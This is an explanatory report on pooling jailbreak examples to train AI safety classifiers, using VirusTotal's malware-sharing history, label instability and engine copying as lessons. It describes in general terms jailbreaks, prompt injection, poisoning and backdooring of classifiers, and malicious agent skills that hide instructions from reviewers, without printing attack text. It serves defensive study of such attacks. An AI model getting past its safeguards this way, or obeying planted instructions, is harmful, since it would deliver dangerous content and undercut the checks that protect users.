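# Crowdsourced jailbreak collections as training data for AI safety classifiers, and what malware repositories teach about building them

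## How safety classifiers learn from attacks, and why a shared corpus is proposed

A safety classifier is a model that checks requests to an AI model, or the AI model's answers, and decides whether to block them. AI companies use safety classifiers to keep their products from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack on a power company. The classifiers learn from examples of earlier attacks, and each company mostly has examples from attacks on its own products. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes that an independent body host datasets that all the companies could train on. A shared corpus is a collection of attacks, outputs and labels that several organisations contribute to and use. Antivirus firms have pooled malicious files in a comparable way since 2004.

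### Jailbreaks, harmful outputs and the place of the classifier

Companies train their AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models usually do refuse when asked plainly. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new trick for every question. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures resistance to jailbreaks separately from refusal of plain requests, because two systems with similar ordinary safety scores can differ a good deal in how easily an attacker can jailbreak them.

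The harmful output is the text a model produces when a safeguard fails. It has a separate name from the prompt because an innocent-looking prompt can produce usable instructions and an alarming one can produce nonsense. The judge is the person or model that decides afterwards whether the attack succeeded. A safety classifier, unlike a judge, runs while the user waits and can block content.

A company can put the classifier in front of the model, behind it, or both. A classifier in front reads only the prompt, which is quick and lets it block a request before the model generates an answer, but it has to judge the prompt without seeing that answer. A classifier behind the model reads the answer, and some classifiers check the text as the model writes it and cut it off midway. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a combination of the two. Prompts with a harm score below 0.3 go straight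 to the model, and the filter blocks those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, and the user gets it only if the answer's score is below 0.5.

Some classifiers need no training. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, a company can ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. It can also train a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations and generally needs retraining for each new version of that model. The company needs labelled examples both to train the probe and to measure how often the general model's answers are wrong.

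### From labelled examples to a cut-off

A safety classifier is trained on texts labeled 1 if it should block them and 0 if it should let them through. Developers usually take a language model that already handles ordinary prose and fine-tune it, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time. For each text, the model produces a score *p* between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the text is harmful. The training program compares the score with the label and computes a penalty, commonly −ln *p* for a harmful text and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. With this formula, the penalty for a jailbreak falls from 1.61 to 0.11 as its score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole set of texts.

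The training procedure doesn't include reasons why a text is harmful. Any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones lowers the penalty, even if it is unrelated to harm, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

A score blocks nothing until somebody sets a cut-off. Developers choose one on labelled texts that they kept out of training, and count two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags as harmful. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) turns the counts into two rates:

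- missed-attack rate = harmful texts let through ÷ all harmful texts
- harmless pass rate = harmless texts let through ÷ all harmless texts

The false-positive rate is one minus the harmless pass rate. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. If *p* is the true probability that a request is harmful, and a missed attack is *k* times as bad as a wrongly blocked request, then blocking is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*). A company that thinks a missed attack is a thousand times worse should therefore block anything with more than about one chance in a thousand of being harmful. To reduce both kinds of error at once, it needs a better classifier, which often requires better training examples.

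### One million requests

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, which is 9,999 harmless requests. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is therefore harmful. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) states that real deployments often require a false-positive rate below 1%.

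Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these classifiers, because one that blocked nothing would still classify about 99.99% of requests correctly. *Reasoning's Razor* found a less extreme form of this problem. When models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, their accuracy rose, but they caught a smaller share of the harmful texts when the false-positive rate had to stay very low.

False positives also fall mostly on harmless requests that resemble attacks. For example, a nurse asks what dose of a drug is fatal, a novelist wants a convincing poisoner, or a network administrator asks how a piece of malware spreads. Suppose that 10,000 of the day's harmless requests are lookalikes of this kind. The company first trains its classifier on attacks and everyday chat. The classifier flags half of the lookalikes and one in 10,000 of the other harmless requests, making 5,099 false positives.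 The company could then collect either more attacks or harmless lookalikes, labelled as harmless. Suppose that training on more attacks would raise the number of attacks caught from 95 to 99, and that training on the lookalikes would cut the share of them wrongly flagged from 50% to 2%.

| Training examples | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are deserved |
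|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and everyday chat | 5 | 5,099 | 1.8% |
| The same, with more attacks | 1 | 5,099 | 1.9% |
| The same, with harmless lookalikes | 5 | 299 | 24% |

Stopping the four extra attacks may still matter more than sparing the 4,800 users, if one of the four was a serious attempt at a weapon. But a company that turns away thousands of legitimate users a day will come under pressure to raise the cut-off, and then it will miss more attacks. Training on lookalikes reduces the number of legitimate users blocked, so the company can use a lower cut-off.

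The invented figures reflect a known fault. *InjecGuard* (2024) studies classifiers that guard against prompt injection, a related attack in which somebody plants instructions in the text a model processes. It traces false positives to the classifiers judging text by single words, so that they flag harmless sentences containing words common in such attacks. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses the term "pseudo-harm" for the wider category of harmless text that a classifier rejects because it superficially resembles harmful text. Some recent classifiers still have this fault. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a classifier called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one such trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while two other classifiers flagged none.

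Developers respond by deliberately mixing harmless and malicious text in the training data. The training set in *CAPTURE* (2025) combined 14 open collections of harmless text with 12 of malicious text, and added harmless examples generated around the trigger words. A shared corpus that held only successful attacks would therefore supply just one of the two kinds of examples a classifier needs, arguably the kind that is easier to find volunteers for.

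Attacks usually make up a far larger share of training sets than of real traffic, because a classifier would learn very little about attacks from a set with only one in 10,000 texts. Its scores therefore have to be adjusted for real traffic. If half the training texts were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful, provided half of all requests are harmful. At the invented company the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or roughly one chance in 1,100. Because this adjustment depends on a company's own traffic, companies can share examples but each has to set its own cut-off.

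### Why one company's examples are not enough

An attack that works on one model often works on others. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from three families and found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it worked more strongly on the first model and when the two models were more alike. This tendency has many exceptions, especially when the second model has had heavy safety training.

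*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke its counterpart only about 7% less often. But the most effective attack template, a reusable frame around a harmful request, was the same for both models in just 27% of pairs. If larger models behave similarly, companies have good reason to pool a broad range of attacks, but little reason to trust one another's rankings of them. An attack that fails against a company's current model is still worth having as a training example, because the next model may be vulnerable to it.

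Each company, however, sees only the attacks that people try on its own products or choose to report to it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a flaw that affects five companies has to file five reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the non-disclosure agreements in company reward programmes do not clearly permit a researcher to tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would route reports to everyone affected. Such a centre is a clearinghouse if it is independent, receives attack reports, grades them and passes them to the affected companies.

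A company can also have a language model write attacks to order, as Anthropic did in training its Constitutional Classifiers. This produces many examples with little effort, but they probably lean towards methods the company already knew to ask for. Some material is scarce in every source. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues found no Italian collection of conversations labelled by type of jailbreak, so they built one for *Guarding the Guardrails*. An attacker can spread harmful intent over several turns that are each harmless when read alone, so a corpus needs whole conversations, not just single prompts, to capture such attacks.

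Antivirus firms faced much the same problem, since a malicious file that reaches one firm's customers will soon reach another's. They responded with multi-scanner repositories, of which VirusTotal is the best known. These services run each submitted file through many vendors' scanners, called engines, and store the file and the verdicts. Engines can return different verdicts on the same file, so people who use the verdicts as training labels often apply a threshold rule, labeling a file malicious when at least *t* engines flag it. An engine's verdict on the same file can also change between consecutive scans, which is called a label flip.

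### Five questions for any shared corpus

Companies may be reluctant to contribute to a shared corpus, because handing over a successful attack helps their competitors and admits that their own safeguard failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies already have a motive to understate how serious a jailbreak is, to protect their reputation. Outside researchers have other concerns, including pay, credit and the legal risk of having probed a product in violation of its terms of use.

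Accepting submissions from strangers makes a corpus broader, but it also allows an attacker to poison it by submitting false or crafted examples that worsen any classifier trained on it. Poisoning can degrade the classifier generally or create a backdoor, where the classifier behaves normally except when a chosen trigger is present.

Users of the corpus will have to decide whose labels to trust, because people labeling in good faith disagree even on simple questions. In the study by Chang and colleagues, two researchers independently marked 1,200 responses as refusals or not, and their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging whether a response is dangerous is harder than judging whether it is a refusal, and companies use different standards. A threshold rule over several judges gives a single label, but someone still has to choose the judges and the value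 of *t*.

A shared corpus needs rules about who can access it, because attackers would want the examples as much as the companies and academic researchers who want them for defence. Attackers could use the attacks that still work and learn which ones defenders already know. The rules can differ for different parts of the collection, since a prompt, a harmful output and a label alone are not equally dangerous to release.

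Hosting a jailbreak collection can itself cause harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* calls jailbreak benchmarking "inherently dual-use", and the same is true of a standing collection. It puts previously scattered material in one place, where a thief could take it all in a single break-in. The outputs may be more dangerous than the prompts, because correct weapon instructions remain dangerous long after the company has fixed the flaw that produced them. Some material is a legal risk as soon as it arrives. The child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that a reporting system can unintentionally distribute illegal images of abuse.

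## How VirusTotal gets competing firms to contribute

Antivirus firms compete for the same customers, yet dozens of them run their scanners on VirusTotal, where anyone can see which malicious files each scanner missed. They take part because they get new malware and each other's verdicts in return. By 2016, some firms were using the verdicts without supplying a scanner, so VirusTotal changed its rules to stop them.

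### One file's path through the service

The Spanish security company Hispasec launched VirusTotal in June 2004 with a handful of scanners, and Google bought it in 2012 (Randy Abrams, *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*, 2017). The service now uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists of web addresses, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*.

Suppose an office worker uploads an odd-looking attachment to VirusTotal's website. Each engine scans the file, using settings its vendor chose, and returns either nothing or a short name for the threat it found. VirusTotal shows these verdicts side by side in a public report and keeps the file. Other users can add comments and vote on whether the file is harmful. Abrams considered the votes worthless because people often vote against obviously harmless files, such as empty archives.

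The vendors get the results too. In one of Abrams's examples, 48 of 57 engines flagged a file called HaoYu.exe, but the engine from Symantec, then one of the big antivirus firms, did not. VirusTotal forwards malware to the labs whose engines missed it, so Symantec's analysts could expect a copy of a threat that most of their rivals had already found. They could then protect customers who had never heard of VirusTotal. Such a file is unusually valuable to a vendor that trains its scanner on examples, because it shows exactly where the scanner goes wrong. The equivalent for an AI company would be a jailbreak that its own safety classifier missed but other companies' classifiers caught.

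Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal can't take it back. VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) preserves terms dated January 2021, which have since been replaced. Under those terms, anyone who uploads a file grants an irrevocable licence to use and distribute it, and VirusTotal's partners receive it immediately. The terms include a warning, in capital letters, not to send anything you don't want to share.

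### What each party gives and gets

| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| User | A copy of the file, permanently | A free report with the engines' verdicts |
| Antivirus vendor | A working engine, whose misses the public can see | New malware, other engines' verdicts, files its own engine missed |
| Paying subscriber | A fee | Advanced search, file downloads, more automated requests |
| Owner | Computers, storage and staff | Subscription income and data for its own security products |

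A vendor that takes part risks embarrassment, since a journalist or rival could count its misses and publish a ranking. VirusTotal therefore forbids using its results to compare antivirus products. Such comparisons could also be misleading, because the engines on the service lack some of the protections in the products people install. For example, Symantec's engine on VirusTotal missed HaoYu.exe, but its customers may still have been protected from the file.

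Vendors also control much of what they reveal. Abrams describes vendors that keep some detections off VirusTotal so that malware authors can't use the service to check whether a new program will evade detection. Vendors can also try more aggressive settings there before putting them on customers' machines. This freedom lets vendors give up less by contributing, but it also means a verdict on VirusTotal may not be the vendor's best judgement.

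Subscribers face a similar trade. A company can pay VirusTotal to analyse a confidential document without sharing it with anyone else, but according to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the report contains no verdicts from the antivirus partners. To get those verdicts, the company has to let the partners have the file.

Google's position as VirusTotal's owner is more awkward, because it sells security products that compete with those of contributors. When Google launched Google Threat Intelligence, a paid product built partly on VirusTotal, VirusTotal (2024) promised that the product would have the same access to the crowdsourced data as every other partner. Contributors have to take that largely on trust. An AI company that hosted a jailbreak corpus for its competitors would have to make a similar promise, and might have more trouble convincing them.

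### The dispute of May 2016

By 2016, younger security firms, some worth more than $1 billion, were selling products as replacements for traditional antivirus software. They said that older firms relied on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, while their own products used machine learning and monitored how programs behaved. The older firms replied that they used these methods too. Some of the younger firms subscribed to VirusTotal and could see verdicts from firms such as Symantec and Trend Micro, but had no engine on the service to provide verdicts in return.

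On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* announced two conditions. Scanning companies now had to add their own scanner to the public service to receive antivirus verdicts through VirusTotal's API. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews from testers who followed the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. VirusTotal also reminded vendors not to copy one another's detections without checking them.

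VirusTotal was withholding verdicts from firms without an engine, but those firms could still get the files. A firm that trains a scanner needs both, because a file without a verdict is an unlabelled example. The Register's *Infosec freeloaders not welcome as malware silo VirusTotal gets tough* wrongly reported that firms which didn't share samples would have to find their malware elsewhere.

Raimund Genes, the chief technology officer of Trend Micro, based his case for the rule in *All in for security* mainly on the argument that newcomers had used VirusTotal as a training pool for their machine-learning systems. Harmless files wrongly labelled as malware corrupt such a pool, and it takes human analysts to keep them out. Trend Micro was then receiving about 700,000 program files a day from its customers, its own searches and exchanges with other firms. In Genes's view, the newcomers were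 collecting labels from analysis that the established vendors had paid for. Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* quotes a sharper version of the charge, that some firms used VirusTotal's data as their "effective pattern file" while advertising that their products needed no patterns.

Genes was talking about competitors, and he openly wanted to see how well their engines worked, but others made the same accusation. *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016), a Reuters dispatch carried in Arab News, reported that executives on both sides said some security companies relied completely on the database and kept their own analysis private for fear of being found out. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing firm AV-TEST, also said that some newer companies secretly depended on older companies' data. Nobody published figures on how many did so.

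SentinelOne, one of the younger firms, said that VirusTotal had cut it off. Its chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, told Reuters that the company had been willing to take part but that VirusTotal "didn't have a way for us". SentinelOne's product judged programs by their behaviour, which is hard to do in a service that mostly inspects files. In Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security’s ‘Old Guard’ And New Generation*, Scott Gainey, a senior vice president at the firm, said the change seemed designed to hurt companies like his, probably under pressure from older vendors that felt threatened.

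The older companies certainly pressed for the change, as Reuters reported. VirusTotal also asked only new scanners for certification, which favoured existing vendors. But it offered the excluded firms a way back in, which a service trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to do. The technical objection is harder to judge. It was probably a real obstacle for a product that detected malware mainly by its behaviour, but a weaker excuse for one that could also assess a file without running it.

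Other firms played down the change. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told customers five days after the announcement that nothing had changed for them, because it would still receive all the file samples and used its own analysis system, WildFire, to decide which were malicious. Cylance said it had already given up the verdicts in late April, after deciding not to share its technology, and had not suffered. Its research chief said many rival products were "simply not functioning right now". Marx, however, expected detection rates to fall at firms that lost access. None of them offered measurements, and the vendors had customers to reassure, so it remains unclear how much protection anyone lost.

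### The free-rider problem in numbers

A free rider benefits from something others provide without contributing to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two vendors. Each gains 5 from seeing the other's verdicts and loses 2, in engineering work and exposure, by putting its engine on the service. Under the rule, a vendor received the other's verdicts only if it contributed, whereas before it had received them either way.

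| A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs before the rule (A, B) | Payoffs after the rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Contributes | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Contributes | Stays out | −2, 5 | −2, 0 |
| Stays out | Contributes | 5, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Before the rule, A did better by staying out, whatever B did. If B contributed, A got 5 instead of 3, and if B stayed out, A got 0 instead of −2. B was in the same position, so two self-interested vendors would both stay out and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had contributed.

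With the rule in place, if B contributes, A gets 3 by contributing and 0 by staying out. If B stays out, A should still stay out. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both vendors contribute and one where both stay out, and the rule alone can't move them from one to the other. VirusTotal could rely on the rule in 2016 because dozens of vendors were already contributing. A new jailbreak corpus couldn't, because with no members it would have no verdicts to withhold.

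VirusTotal says the older vendors joined before there was any rule because they received new malware from the public in exchange. That malware was useful to a vendor even if no competitor took part. If it is worth 3 and goes only to contributors, a vendor that contributes alone gets 1 instead of −2, and contributing is the better choice whatever the other vendor does. By 2016, firms such as Palo Alto Networks could get the files as subscribers without supplying an engine, so they no longer had this reason to contribute. The organisers of a jailbreak corpus could start in the same way, by collecting attacks from the public and giving them first to the companies that contribute.

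The numbers also help explain why some firms stayed out. SentinelOne bought a replacement data feed, which made VirusTotal's verdicts less valuable to it. If those verdicts were worth only 1 more than the replacement, joining at a cost of 2 would have left SentinelOne worse off. A firm that considers its detection methods its main asset may put the cost much higher than 2, even though, as Genes pointed out, other vendors would see its verdicts and not its algorithms. Similarly, an AI company that can generate plenty of good training attacks itself would lose little by being excluded.

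A vendor could also meet the rule with little effort by supplying a poor engine, or one that copied other engines' verdicts. The certification requirement makes this harder. In August 2016, AMTSO's *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* gave more detailed guidance under the heading "No free ride". It recommended that testers confirm they had not based the certification test on files available from the service. Otherwise a firm that had memorised other vendors' verdicts on those files could pass without being able to detect anything new. AMTSO also wanted vendors to share samples in both directions and services to treat old and new engines alike. A certificate can't guarantee that a vendor will provide its best detections once it has joined.

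### Who joined after the rule

CrowdStrike, one of the firms Reuters had named as likely to lose access, had its engine on VirusTotal within four months. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative* (2016) that the company had contributed the machine-learning part of its system after talks with VirusTotal about compatibility. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Dmitri Alperovitch, said being on VirusTotal would help people see for themselves how well the engine worked. Invincea, another young firm, announced a day later that it was joining VirusTotal and AMTSO, according to Softpedia.

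SentinelOne and Cylance were still outside VirusTotal in August 2016. Gainey told Menn that, as far as SentinelOne knew, VirusTotal still had no interface for a behaviour-based product. Cylance's chief executive pointed out that his company could still get samples, and said losing the verdicts had made no difference. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks appear in a later list of vendor contact addresses on Ecosyste.ms, which suggests they eventually supplied engines.

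VirusTotal continued to apply the certification requirement. When Cybereason joined, it agreed to a review by the testing firm SE Labs (VirusTotal, 2017), and FireEye agreed to one by AV-TEST (VirusTotal, 2019). Endgame, another newer firm, contributed its machine-learning engine and joined AMTSO.

CrowdStrike added its engine to VirusTotal after talks that began around the time of the announcement, so the rule very probably led the company to join. The evidence is weaker for firms that joined later, because by then a place on VirusTotal was also good publicity, which a young vendor might have wanted anyway.

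### What contributors get now

In 2016 Reuters reported that VirusTotal received about 400,000 files a day, while Silicon UK reported more than a million daily submissions. The second figure may include web addresses and repeat uploads. In October 2025 VirusTotal reorganised its prices into four tiers, which it described as a simpler system with a free option for contributors (VirusTotal, 2025).

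| Tier | Intended for | Main features | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Individual researchers, academics and teachers | File and web-address scanning, public API | Free |
| Contributor | Firms that supply engines | "Feed of blindspots", discounts linked to contribution | From free |
| Lite | Small teams and early-stage startups | Search, file downloads, private scanning | From $5,000 |
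| Duet | Large organisations | All features, many automated requests | Depends on size and contribution |

The "blindspots" are presumably malicious files that a vendor's own engine misses. If so, this free benefit for contributors is a new name for what VirusTotal used to describe as forwarding. Contributors also get priority support and early access to new features. Security vendors that supply no detections have no tier, and VirusTotal explained the omission by reaffirming its 2016 policy. VirusTotal therefore now rewards vendors that contribute as well as penalizing those that don't. The rewards matter most to a vendor that could manage without the others' verdicts but wants to know what its scanner misses.

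### Scanning AI models and agent skills

VirusTotal has also begun to check material made for AI systems. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, now shows VirusTotal's results beside the files, under a collaboration that VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025. Much of the danger is ordinary malware delivered in model files, some of which can run hidden code when opened.

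Agent skills are closer to jailbreaks. An AI agent is a model that can carry out actions on a computer, and a skill is a package that teaches it a new task, mostly through written instructions. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 3,000 skills for an agent called OpenClaw, hundreds of which had malicious characteristics. A single publisher was responsible for 314 malicious skills. One of these, advertised as a source of financial data, contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its setup instructions told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. VirusTotal caught it with Code Insight, a tool in which a Google language model reads the whole package and describes what it would do. VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 agent skills by October 2026, according to its report *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions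 from Reviewers* (2026).

OpenClaw uses these verdicts to screen skills in its marketplace. When somebody publishes a skill, OpenClaw computes a hash of the package, a fingerprint that changes if any character in the package changes. If VirusTotal already has a Code Insight verdict for that hash, OpenClaw uses it. Otherwise, OpenClaw uploads the package for analysis. It automatically approves benign skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day. OpenClaw warned its users that a carefully written prompt injection would not show up in a threat database.

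Dozens of competing engines judge an ordinary program on VirusTotal, but a single Google model gives the verdict that decides whether a skill is published. VirusTotal is also trying to recruit outside AI engines. It took on Exodia Labs to examine browser extensions, and later added an engine for extensions to a popular code editor (*Crowdsourced AI += Knostic*, 2026). Each covers a particular type of file, so it is too early to tell whether competing firms will pool their judgements of text as they have for programs.

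Prompts are also difficult to share because they are often private. In April 2026, VirusTotal described two experimental plug-ins that let AI agents check files before using them. By default, one looks up only the hashes of an agent's instruction files and doesn't upload the text. This protects the user's privacy, but the plug-in can then recognise only exact copies of files that VirusTotal already has. Changing one word of a known jailbreak gives it a new hash, so companies that want to train classifiers on each other's attacks will have to share the text.

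## What a year of daily VirusTotal labels showed

A company that trains a scanner on VirusTotal's files has to reduce the 65 or so verdicts in each report to one label, malicious or clean. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan the same 14,423 files every day for more than a year to see how much that label is affected when engines disagree or change their verdicts. Labels were far steadier when two engines had to agree than when one was enough, but a steady label could still be wrong.

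### How researchers were choosing labels

Zhu and colleagues began with 115 conference papers from 2008 to 2018 that relied on VirusTotal. In 22 of them, the researchers didn't clearly explain how they turned verdicts into labels. Of the other 93, 82 used a threshold rule. Fifty of those set *t* = 1, so a file counted as malware if even one engine flagged it. Another 24 required a larger number of engines, and eight required a percentage of them. Most of these researchers picked the threshold by hand without testing it. In 104 of the 115 papers, the researchers scanned each file only once.

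### Two and a half million flips

The main experiment used Windows programs that people first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half of the files had at least one detection that day, and the rest had none. The researchers requested a new scan every day until 30 September 2019 and lost 18 of the 396 days to technical faults. They collected about 342 million verdicts from 65 engines. They didn't know which files were really malicious, so this part of the study could measure changes in the verdicts and agreement between engines, but not accuracy.

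The engines produced 2,571,809 label flips, less than 1% of the verdicts. But 91% of the files had at least one flip, and those files averaged 196 each. Every file that some engine flagged on the first day had at least one flip later. One engine, AegisLab, accounted for 14% of all flips.

About 68% of the flips were part of a glitch in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back a day later. Zhu and colleagues call these hazard flips, after a term for brief false signals in electronic circuits. They recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days, which is enough to spot most hazard flips.

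They inferred the causes from the version number and update date that VirusTotal reports for each engine:

- 67% of flips came after the vendor had updated the engine.
- 15% came from an engine with the same version number and update date on both days. The researchers had no good explanation for these.
- 3% came from VirusTotal running different versions of an engine on different machines. A mix-up of this kind on day 175 probably explains why CrowdStrike's verdicts on 3,739 files changed and then changed back.
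- For the remaining 15%, the reports lacked the necessary information.

Waiting a few weeks before collecting labels, as some researchers had done to avoid the problem, would have helped little. By day 50, only 9.4% of the files had settled, meaning that none of their 65 verdicts would change again before the study ended. When the 15 most changeable engines were ignored, 43% of the files were settled on the first day, but getting most files to settle quickly required discarding most of the engines.

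### One vote or two

Individual flips matter less if the final label depends on several engines, because one engine's change often cancels another's. Zhu and colleagues applied different thresholds to each day's verdicts and counted the files whose final label changed at least once during the study.

| Threshold | Always clean | Always malicious | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
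| *t* = 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
| *t* = 40 | 53.3% | 16.4% | 30.2% |

At a threshold of one flag (*t* = 1), two researchers who scanned the same files on different days could disagree about as many as four files in ten. Nearly all of the 6,004 unstable files had no flags on the first day. Of the files that started with no flags, 81% got at least one during the following year, often from a single engine. Requiring a second flag removes most of these cases. Very high thresholds are also unstable, because a file with about 40 flags can cross the threshold when one engine changes its verdict. For every threshold from 2 to 31, fewer than 10% of files changed labels.

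These files were all Windows programs from a single day. The researchers also followed 2,071 Android apps for 46 days and again found that most flips were short glitches, although different engines caused them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) later studied the same question with a far larger collection in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*.

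### The arithmetic of the threshold rule

A simple model shows why *t* = 1 is also risky for accuracy. Suppose that each of 65 engines wrongly flags 1% of clean files, and that the engines make their mistakes independently. The chance that exactly *i* engines flag a given clean file is

C(65, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(65 − *i*)

where C(65, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* engines out of 65. The results are 52.0% for no engines, 34.2% for one, 11.0% for two, 2.3% for three and 0.4% for four. The threshold rule mislabels the file whenever *t* or more engines flag it. The chance of that is 48% at *t* = 1, 14% at *t* = 2 and 0.05% at *t* = 5. In a collection of 100,000 clean files, the rule would label about 48,000 as malware at *t* = 1 and only about 50 at *t* = 5.

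If ten of the 65 engines repeat the verdict of one source, and that source is also wrong on 1% of clean files, then each clean file it wrongly flags gets ten votes at once.

| Threshold | Clean files mislabelled, 65 independent engines | Clean files mislabelled, ten engines copying one source |
|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 48% | 43% |
| *t* = 2 | 14% | 11% |
| *t* = 5 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| *t* = 10 | about one in a billion | 1.0% |

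At *t* = 5 the copying makes errors 20 times as common, and the rule mislabels about 1,000 of the 100,000 clean files. Raising the threshold to 10 hardly helps, because the ten copies can reach it without any other engine. At *t* = 1 the copying slightly reduces errors, because there are fewer separate sources of error. The copying therefore increases errors at the thresholds a careful researcher would choose. Counting the ten copies as a single vote solves the problem, lowering the error rate at *t* = 5 from about 1% to about 0.025%.

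Real verdicts show the same clustering of mistakes. In *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015), about 10% of some 2,000 clean programs were flagged by at least one of 59 engines, and 11 were flagged by more than five. If the engines had made mistakes independently, the 10% figure would mean that each wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of clean programs. The chance of six or more flagging any given clean program would be around one in a billion, so even one such program in the collection would have been very unlikely. The engines may have shared information, or the 11 programs may have had features that misled many engines separately. Either way, a threshold rule gives poor protection against such mistakes.

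A high threshold also misses malware, especially new malware that few engines recognise yet. *MH-1M* (2025) describes eight versions of an Android malware collection, labelled with thresholds from 1 to 8. The share of malware caught fell considerably as the threshold rose, and the paper recommends a threshold of 4. In *LAMDA* (2025), another Android collection, raising the threshold from 4 to 10 removed 58% of the malware. The remaining malware was easier to tell apart from clean apps, so a scanner tested only on those files would probably look better than it was.

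### Engines that share a source

The assumption of independence was badly wrong for some engines. Zhu and colleagues measured how similar each pair of engines' verdicts on the same file were over time, and grouped engines with nearly identical histories. The strictest grouping put 16 of the 65 engines into five clusters. The six engines in the largest cluster were Ad-Aware, BitDefender, Emsisoft, ESET-NOD32, GData and MicroWorld-eScan. Any two of them had nearly identical histories on about 98% of files. Files that every engine considered clean can't explain this, because they made up much less of the collection. Another cluster contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines.

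Some of the overlap comes from ordinary business ties between vendors. AVG and Avast, which formed their own cluster, had merged into one company, and ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine. Rashed and Suarez-Tangil's *An Analysis of Android Malware Classification Services* lists Emsisoft, G Data and Tencent as users of BitDefender's technology, and Qihoo 360 as a user of both BitDefender's and Avira's. These firms can sell competing products and still contribute largely the same verdicts to VirusTotal.

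Vendors also learn from the same reports. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 security vendors harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and contained traceable web addresses. Four central vendors redistributed much of the information from the analysis, while most others used such information without passing it on. A mistake at one of the four could presumably spread to many engines, even without licensing deals between them.

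Zhu and colleagues looked for engines that follow others by counting how often one engine's flip came within seven days after another engine made the same flip. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure often changed their verdicts after other engines did. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove copying, because two vendors may react to the same outside blocklist at different speeds. An engine that flips constantly will also seem to follow others by chance, and AegisLab and F-Secure had the most flips. Firmer evidence of copying comes from experiments in which testers planted false verdicts on clean files and other vendors adopted them.

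A corpus of jailbreaks could easily have the same problem. Two companies that build their safety classifiers from the same open model, or train them on the same public examples, are likely to make many of the same mistakes. *MalDICT* (2023) describes one remedy: counting each group of antivirus products with known ties as a single vote. When at least five unrelated products then agreed on what a file did, they were rarely wrong. This works only if the ties are known, so members of a shared corpus would have to disclose what their classifiers are built on.

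### Stable labels that are wrong

Avast-Mobile, one of the 65 engines, never changed a verdict during the study because it labelled every file clean, including thousands that dozens of other engines flagged. A flip, by contrast, can be an improvement, for example when a vendor updates its engine to recognise a new threat. A shared corpus should therefore keep every dated verdict, so that users can tell a correction from a glitch.

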